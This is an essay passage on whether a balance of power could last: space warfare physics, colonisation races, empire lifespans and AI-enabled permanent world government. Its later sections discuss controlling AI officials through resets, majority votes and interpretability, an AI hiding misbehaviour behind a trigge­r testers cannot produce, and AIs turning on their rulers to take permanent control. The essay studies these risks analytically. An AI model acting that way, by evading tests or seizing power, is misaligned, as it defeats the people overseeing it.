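| 99% | 10.1 years | 37 days | 131 megatons |

For comparison, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested released about 50 megatons.

A power that could use all the light of its star would have enough energy to send ships at close to light speed. Getting a 1,000-tonne ship to 90 per cent of light speed takes as much energy as the world now uses in nearly 200 years, but the Sun puts out that much in less than a thousandth of a second.

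Stopping is harder, because lasers at home can push a ship up to speed but the ship has to carry its own fuel for braking. Suppose its exhaust leaves at a tenth of light speed, about the most that fusion could achieve. To stop one tonne from 90 per cent of light speed, the ship must start braking with a mass of about 2.5 million tonnes. From 10 per cent of light speed, it needs only 2.7 tonnes. An army that meant to occupy the system would therefore probably travel slowly, and the defenders might have 90 years to prepare. They would also have the industry of a whole star system, while the attackers' reinforcements would be a century away.

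Colonists bound for an empty system have the same trouble braking, but they face no defenders and can send something tiny. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors, then using about six hours of the Sun's output to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. MacAskill similarly estimates that minutes or hours of that output could send small craft to all the stars of the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. These energy estimates follow from known physics, but the probes are conjecture, because each would have to carry a machine that could build an entire industry out of local rock. Armstrong and Sandberg put the machine's mass at about 30 grams.

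### Weapons that do not have to stop

A projectile only has to hit its target. Launching 10,000 one-kilogram projectiles at 90 per cent of light speed would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in three millionths of a second. A defence that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would let ten through, each with more than half the energy of the largest bomb ever tested. A planet cannot be moved out of the way, so its owner could lose its cities even if no attacker could ever occupy it.

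The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, still expects a well-prepared defender to have the advantage. The defender only has to blind a projectile's sensors and push it off course, not destroy it. Millidge does not calculate the energy this takes, but a rough estimate supports him. Pushing a one-kilogram projectile sideways at a kilometre a second by vaporising part of its surface takes roughly 10 million joules, about a ten-billionth of the projectile's kinetic energy. Even if only a millionth of the defender's beam hit the target, the defence would use 10,000 times less energy than the attack.

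The doubtful part of the defence is finding the projectile, because attackers would keep it cold and dark. Distant sentries would give limited warning, since their signals would travel only slightly faster than the projectile. A sentry one light year out gives 41 days' warning of a projectile at 90 per cent of light speed, and less than four days at 99 per cent. Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, thinks detection probably favours the defender, but nobody has shown that it does.

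Lasers give no warning at all, but their owners have to aim at where the target used to be. Suppose a space habitat changes its speed by 10 metres a second, in a direction the attacker cannot predict, just after the light that the attacker will aim by has left. Ignoring gravity, an attacker with one beam 300 kilometres wide, which can fire at 1,000 different spots a second, faces these figures:

| | From a star 10 light years away | From the Andromeda galaxy |
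|---|---|---|
| Age of the information when the beam arrives | 20 years | 5 million years |
| How far the habitat may have drifted | 6 million km | 0.17 light years |
| Time to sweep the area where it might be | 3 weeks | 3.5 billion years |

Distance therefore protects moving targets extremely well between galaxies and much less well between neighbouring stars. A power with one habitat ten light years from its enemy would be in serious danger. One with millions of scattered habitats could survive for longer, although its enemy could use a star to power many beams.

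An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that Millidge gets the optics of such lasers badly wrong. Millidge thinks an aperture thousands of kilometres across could focus a beam on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy. By the standard formula, an infrared laser would need an aperture of about 190 million kilometres, wider than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The critique puts the error at ten orders of magnitude, which is about right for how thinly the beam would spread, though the aperture is too small by a factor of only about 100,000. The correction strengthens Millidge's conclusion because it makes attacks between galaxies harder. The blogger sgeos (2026), in *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, also finds that most such attacks fail because the attacker cannot deliver the energy to the target, however much it can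 produce.

At ten light years, an aperture of less than 1,000 kilometres would be enough. Millidge accepts that war between neighbouring stars would be much more evenly balanced, with only a small advantage for the defender. He expects rival colonists who reach a galaxy at about the same time to fight short wars until one of them wins. After that, he expects attacks between galaxies to be rare. If he is right, distance could preserve a balance between galaxies, but rivals from Earth who spread through the Milky Way would still fight until one of them won.

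Millidge also assumes nearly ideal defenders, who are as strong as their attackers, united, and willing to give up the convenience of living around stars to be harder to hit. He leaves out spies and third parties, and he sets hacking aside because he thinks cryptography will favour the defender. His argument depends a good deal on that last assumption, because an attack on software would need no fuel and could cross ten light years in ten years.

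### Fear, hidden weapons and slow messages

An attacker might also send a machine that copies itself. A one-tonne probe that doubled its mass every month would match the mass of the Earth in about six years if it had enough material, though the doubling rate is a guess. Defenders would have to find it in the early months, perhaps on one comet among billions. Millidge thinks a power that tracked every sizeable object in its territory could do this in peacetime, but would find it harder under bombardment.

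Distance also makes promises hard to police. If a colony starts building forbidden weapons, a neighbour ten light years away sees this ten years later. A fleet sent immediately at half the speed of light would arrive 30 years after the violation began. By then, industry that doubled every two years would have grown more than 30,000-fold, unless it had reached the limits of the colony's star. AI enforcers could travel with the colonists, but if one failed, help would take decades to arrive.

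Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) that colonists would evolve into different species with different cultures and political aims. In Torres's view, these groups would have reason to fear one another, no government could keep order across the distances between them, and deterrence would be unreliable. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney made a related argument about the solar system, where independent colonies might learn to steer asteroids into each other's worlds. He thinks humanity should give up large-scale colonisation, at least for now.

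Both arguments rest largely on conjecture about what colonists would want. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay on asteroids as weapons, replies that armed forces usually seek particular objectives, such as territory, rather than maximum damage. It adds that a civilisation able to move large asteroids at will would probably have better weapons anyway. Those weapons would also threaten the target. Torres's argument is also weaker if colonists can scatter, since a first strike that leaves most of the victim's habitats intact invites retaliation for little gain. But deterrence requires the victim to know who attacked, and the victim may not be able to tell where a dark projectile came from.

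Some dangers would not weaken with distance. Stone has listed risks to whole galaxies and says that nearly all of them either spread by themselves or have unlimited range. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists do not know whether anyone could trigger it. If it were possible, more independent powers would mean more risk. If a thousand powers each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing it, the total risk would be 0.1 per cent per year, and their balance would more likely than not end within a thousand years.

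### The lead before colonisation

None of this protects rivals who are still on the same planet. In *War in space*, Wiblin concludes from Millidge's analysis that a colonisation phase of a few million years would determine almost the entire long-run allocation of resources. If so, the most important contest might be over who gets to take part in that phase.

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. As Davidson points out in his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, a country that seized everything beyond the Earth would control more than 99.9 per cent of the solar system's resources. He leaves open whether a country could do this without already dominating the Earth. A country with 60 per cent of world output might claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, particularly if other countries saw the danger.

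A country with a head start could widen its lead even without using force. Suppose two countries build solar collectors in space, each doubles its total every year, and one starts two years before the other. The first always has four times as many, so when the room or material runs out it has 80 per cent of the collectors. If the totals doubled every month instead, the same head start would leave the first country with nearly all of them.

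A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks whoever first starts building a swarm of collectors around the Sun has a high chance of a decisive advantage, and that this is probably only 10 to 35 years away. Another commenter suspects the contest would be over before then, because economies on Earth still have much room to grow.

The United States already has a large lead in launching rockets. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the country around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. It also discusses whether the United States could use this lead to keep rivals out of space.

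Weapons in orbit are one way to do that. Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defence programme, calls for interceptors in space that can hit missiles while their engines are still burning. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from the think tank FPRI, traces the idea to an American air force programme of 1961. An interceptor that can hit a rising missile can probably also hit a rocket carrying a satellite.

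Launch capacity matters because a defence based in orbit needs many interceptors. Each one circles the Earth and is out of range of a given launch site most of the time. An interceptor that can reach launches up to 600 kilometres away covers about 0.2 per cent of the Earth's surface at any moment, so keeping one in range of the site takes about 450 interceptors, if they are spread evenly. Stopping ten rockets that leave the same site together takes about 4,500.

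Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, firing lasers at them from the ground or striking American launch sites, all of which the episode considers. *The Final Frontier* (2025), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that China is already preparing to attack the satellites that American forces rely on for communication and targeting. The lead also depends heavily on SpaceX, which carries out five of every six American launches, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

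A blockade of space would be especially dangerous because the interceptors used for it might also stop a rival's nuclear missiles, which would tempt the rival to attack before the system was complete. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to impose a blockade but refrain from using it.

The episode suggests that the American lead in launch could shape a grand bargain with China even if there is never a space race. Davies, Francois and Polanco (2026), in *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, describe a similar incentive in a formal model, in which governments help their own companies become better at fighting over resources in space because this gets them better terms in a treaty that bans such fighting. Launch dominance could therefore end the balance through a lopsided settlement before anyone colonised space.

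### Racing for the stars

If several powers leave Earth, speed may matter more than leaving first. Suppose one power launches probes at 99 per cent of light speed and another follows a year later at 99.9 per cent. The second wave overtakes the first about 110 light years out. By then the first wave has reached some 20,000 of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars. The faster probes need three and a half times as much energy per kilogram, but that is little compared with the gain of reaching nearly all the stars first. A leader that wanted the whole galaxy would have to launch at the highest possible speed or stop its rivals from launching.

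The economist Robin Hanson studied what such a race does to the colonists in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists settle an oasis and use its resources to launch "seeds" towards others, where the seeds do the same. Since nothing travels faster than light, those behind the frontier cannot easily control those on it. If each hop is ten light years at half the speed of light, a group that spends 100 years at each star advances one hop every 120 years, while a group that spends only 20 years advances three times as fast. After enough hops, the colonists at the frontier are those who put the most into moving on, whatever the founders wanted. They may use up resources that a slower society would have saved.

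Hanson's conclusion depends on many generations of colonists competing and passing on their habits. Selection would have little time to act if one power sent probes directly from the Sun to every destination, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose. It would also have less variation to act on if every probe carried a fixed set of goals. Rivals could agree to such limits before the first launch, but afterwards they would have no way to catch a group that broke them.

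Separate waves of colonists could make later unification impossible. Within a galaxy, a power seeking dominance would have to take star systems one at a time from owners who had centuries or more to prepare. On the standard account of the universe's expansion, galaxies outside our local group will eventually be so far away that nothing sent from here can ever reach them. Independent powers separated by such distances would be permanently safe from each other. But the world would still have a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense if a single authority had sent out all the colonists and they all continued to enforce the same code.

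## Whether single rule would last, and what the outcome would fix

Unless some hegemon or settlement lasts indefinitely, the world will only alternate between balance and single rule. None ever has, but people who claim that balances must end think AI could produce one that does.

### How long empires have lasted

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, examined 41 ancient empires, which lasted 220 years on average. Their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, which is what a constant yearly risk of collapse produces (here about 0.45 per cent). An empire that had survived for three centuries was therefore about as likely to collapse in the next year as a new one.

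*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) finds the same pattern in a larger list of 168 empires. They lasted 298 years on average, and half lasted no more than 210. If an empire's risk of ending stayed the same as it aged, about six would be expected to last a thousand years, and at least five did.

If empires faced a constant risk of collapse, about eight of those in Arbesman's data would have lasted less than 50 years. Only one did, according to the data reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. This may be because historians don't call a state an empire if it falls apart within a generation, but the numbers would look similar if young empires really were less likely to collapse than old ones.

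A study led by Marten Scheffer found this kind of ageing in 324 premodern states. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the states' risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The three studies disagree about whether states age, but none found that the risk falls as a state gets older, as it would have to for rule to be permanent. At the constant risk that fits Ciliberti's data, an empire has a 3.5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting ten thousand.

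However, single rule can outlast an empire. Ciliberti's list counts each Chinese dynasty separately. The Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties ruled China one after another from 1279 to 1912, for an average of 211 years each, but China had a single government for most of those 633 years. A world state could also change hands without the return of a balance of power.

### Why single rule has ended

One cause is succession. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BC and 1911 also ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. An emperor therefore had one chance in eight of ruling for at least 30 years. Old age alone cannot explain this, because it would have made a reign more likely to end the longer it lasted.

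An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated. Changes of leader may still greatly affect what a government does. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

Faction can also end single rule, because rulers need soldiers and officials, who can launch a coup or stand aside while someone else does. Insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators Svolik counted as losing power unconstitutionally.

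States can also decay until they can no longer survive shocks they would once have withstood. Scheffer and his colleagues suggest that environmental damage and growing inequality weaken states in this way, so a drought or an invasion may only trigger the collapse. Ciliberti puts more weight on the shocks themselves. In his data, empires that lasted less than three centuries were typically still at their full size when they collapsed, while longer-lasting ones shrank during roughly the last fifth of their existence.

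Finally, outside rivals can destroy an empire or change it by example. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. Japan, which had almost completely given up guns, took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

### How AI could remove these causes

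Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that none of these causes would necessarily threaten a world government run by AGI. It would have no foreign enemies, its AI officials would not age, and if they were loyal they would not join a coup. They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this is feasible, but not that anyone is likely to do it.

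The first step is to store the goal without errors. It would be stored as an AI mind, which can judge cases that a written constitution does not cover. Keeping several copies and taking the majority value for each digit protects the data. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. This works only if the errors are independent, which is another reason to keep the copies far apart.

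Perfect storage does not stop an AI from changing its goals as it learns, so the working AIs would need regular resets as well as checks against the original. In a difficult case, the government could start several copies of the original, describe the case to each in a different way and take a majority vote. AIs that had changed less would supervise those that needed long experience to do their jobs.

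Testers could miss some misbehavior even if they could simulate almost any situation. An AI might misbehave only when somebody shows it the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but too hard for the testers to find. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest supervising an AI closely whenever it meets something the testers could not produce, and using tools that read its internal computations. If an argument persuaded every copy of the AI to abandon the original goal, a majority vote among the copies would not protect that goal. The government could guard against this by banning the argument, or even by stopping all philosophy and technological progress.

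The last step is to stop anyone else from becoming powerful enough to overthrow the government. In the most extreme version, a loyal AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with about the computing power of a human brain cost around $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. The cost would have to fall 700-fold to reach 1 per cent of that output, which would take nearly three decades if the price of computing fell tenfold per decade. But much less surveillance might be enough, because the government would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

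### What the argument assumes

The government must already have uncontested military and economic dominance, want to keep it, and know how to build AIs that reliably share its goals. The last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because these AIs need only be about as capable as people, and the government could ban more capable but less trustworthy competitors. Finnveden and his co-authors admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift.

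They allow for a few exceptions. Aliens might be stronger than the government when they first meet, usable resources will eventually run out, and some unforeseen physical event might affect the whole universe. They are also unsure about hacking, because an attack that a decentralised world would survive might bring down a centralised one. They are most confident about the government lasting millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by giving up all further progress.

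The assumption of dominance matters most for whether a balance lasts. The argument explains how a victor could stay in power, but not why there must be a victor. MacAskill points out in his essay for Forethought that individual countries could use the same methods to preserve their own constitutions. If several rivals did so, none would collapse from within as the Soviet Union did, which would remove one way that balances have ended.

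### Ten years that buy twenty

A new government would not need all of this technology on its first day if it could reach MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, at which each period of secure rule lets it secure another twice as long. If the chance of losing power were 5 per cent in the first period and halved in each later one, the rulers would have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping power for ever. Because each period is twice as long as the last, halving the risk per period means cutting the average yearly risk to a quarter each time.

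Past rulers also wanted to use their security to gain more, and the records of empires show no sign that they succeeded. The idea therefore depends on AI giving rulers tools that the Romans and the Ming lacked. Forethought gives a reason rulers might start using them quickly. If AI speeds up technological and political change, a single human lifetime could contain as many upheavals as several centuries do now, and leaders would have to make their governments unusually stable just to survive.

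MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have started such a process, because the liberal values in their constitution have lasted and grown in influence for more than two centuries. The founders' values would determine the distant future only if the United States also won the race to superintelligence and built those values into its AIs.

### How a world government could still fail

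Getting rid of foreign rivals might move the competition inside the government. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay by a writer at the Foresight Institute, argues that concentrating ultimate power in one organisation gives people a strong reason to fight over it and favours the most ruthless. Loyal AIs would not remove this danger if they took orders from a human council, because whoever controlled the council would control the AIs. Factions could also try to capture any procedure for amending the constitution, but a government that closed every route by which people might change its goals could not correct its own mistakes.

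Such a struggle might replace the rulers without ending single rule, as in China. It would bring back a balance only if the factions divided the AIs and weapons between them. A government that depended on one central system would be harder to divide than one with separate regional forces.

Single rule may also stagnate. Bostrom notes that when one state adopts a ruinous economic system today, others may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better ideas may reach it from abroad. A world state would have none of these corrections. Hanson goes further, arguing that large systems tend to rot as they age, and that a rotting world government would have no competitors to replace it.

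Stagnation would make single rule worse but not necessarily shorter, because a world state has no neighbours to take advantage of its weakness. Decay would shorten it, because a government that could no longer run its own surveillance or repair its machines would lose control. Finnveden and his co-authors would reply that AIs can be reset to a version that worked. But a reset restores only the software, and if the world had changed in the meantime, the old version might not know how to run it.

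The most serious danger is a flaw that all the AIs share. A million copies of the same mind protect the government against a fire in a data centre, but any argument or hacker's message that can turn one copy against it can turn them all. Even a yearly risk of this of one in a million would matter over the millions of years that Finnveden and his co-authors consider.

If the AIs turned on their rulers, the result might be permanent rule by the AIs rather than a return to rival human states. That would still fit the claim that balances of power end, but it would defeat the purpose of anyone who had set up the government to preserve human goals.

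### What the outcome would fix

Forethought defines lock-in as happening when some feature of the long-run future is really uncertain before an event and much less uncertain afterwards. That feature does not have to be a particular government. For example, if either the United States or China became a hegemon, its institutions might later change beyond recognition, but the future might still differ greatly depending on which country had won.

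A victory would fix the future according to the winner's goals, while a settlement would divide it according to the rivals' hard power on the day they signed. In the bargaining model, each side's share depends on what it could get by fighting. A country with a tenth of the world's hard power then can expect roughly a tenth of the future, even if it would have become much stronger a generation later. Animals, future generations and people without weapons could win nothing by fighting, so they would get only what the armed parties chose to give them.

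Some people who hope for a peaceful settlement would offer nuclear powers a somewhat larger share than unarmed countries of similar size in return for disarming. This may be necessary to get their consent, but it rewards them for having built the weapons. If other countries expected such an offer, they would have a reason to arm themselves before negotiations began.

The outcome could also preserve bad goals. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic, and a dictator would never have to listen to opposing arguments. Rulers could design new AIs, and perhaps new people, to approve of their rule, and would then not need surveillance to prevent a rebellion.

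But some permanent rules might be good. Most people would probably want a lasting ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, and many would want permanent protection for basic rights. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could block every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The founders would still have to decide who could vote and what counted as reflection, and those choices might last as long as the institution.

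### One power or several?

Bostrom argues for a singleton partly because it could end harmful selection. Suppose one group reinvests everything it produces and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends a tenth of its output on art, leisure and care for others and grows by 9 per cent. If they start equal, after 500 years the first will be about 96 times as large as the second, even though the second may enjoy life more. A singleton could prevent this by changing what competition rewards, for example by taxing growth or guaranteeing each group a share of resources.

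Bostrom himself raises the best objection to a singleton, which is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too, with no other states left as there would be if one of many went bad. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it. That would help prevent stagnation, but it would not help if the central authority itself had bad goals, because the societies would exist only as long as it allowed them to.

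MacAskill worries that a dictatorship would lose the gains from trade between people with different moral views. For example, one power might get 90 per cent of what it values from space and 10 per cent from the Earth, while another has the opposite priorities. Dividing both equally would give each power half of what it wants, but each would get 90 per cent if the first took space and the second took the Earth. A war with even odds would give each 50 per cent on average, before counting the damage.

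This is a strong argument against rule by one person or one ideology, but a weaker one for a balance of power. The trade requires space and the Earth to have different owners, but those owners don't need separate armies. A singleton that protected property and enforced contracts could allow the same trade, and neither side would have to fear that the other would later seize both. In a balance, the stronger side could also use threats to get a better price.

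*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a world with many AI systems may be safer than one with a single system in control, because no single failure would be fatal and more people would be looking for faults. One of its examples is seL4, the core of an operating system, which isolates programs so that an attacker who breaks into one cannot reach the rest. Vehicles protected by seL4 withstood professional hackers in an American military test. But seL4 works because one small, trusted program at the centre enforces the separation, so the example also supports a singleton with very limited powers.

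The essay acknowledges that many independent powers might spread dangerous biotechnology and cyberweapons. A commenter adds that having more AI systems makes it more likely that at least one has good goals, but also that at least one has bad goals. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being trustworthy, independently of the others, the chances are:

| Number of AI systems | At least one is trustworthy | All are trustworthy |
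|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99% | 51% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 11% |

If the trustworthy systems can contain the others, the middle column applies and having more systems is safer. If a single bad system can cause a catastrophe, for example with an engineered disease, the last column applies and having more systems is more dangerous. The offence-defence balance therefore affects both whether several powers can survive and whether their survival is desirable.

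Some who expect a worldwide monopoly on force want AI development to stop for a long time once that monopoly exists, if not sooner. It would remove each rival's excuse that it must keep going because the others will. They also think that keeping the peace is a much narrower task than designing a superintelligence. AIs with the judgement and goodwill of an ordinary researcher might prevent wars if they checked one another's work, but trusting them to build successors far beyond human understanding would be much riskier.

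A pause could become permanent, so its supporters suggest setting deadlines in advance. AI development might resume after 100 years, for example, and the first ship might leave to colonise another star system after 200, unless 80 per cent of the population voted against it. The best objection is that nobody outside the monopoly could enforce those deadlines. Rulers who mainly wanted to stay in power would have reason to extend the pause, because new technology is one of the few things that could threaten them. The AIs that keep the peace could also enforce the deadlines, but only if they kept following the original agreement for a century or more. Supporters accept the danger of stagnation because they think rushing to superintelligence is more dangerous.
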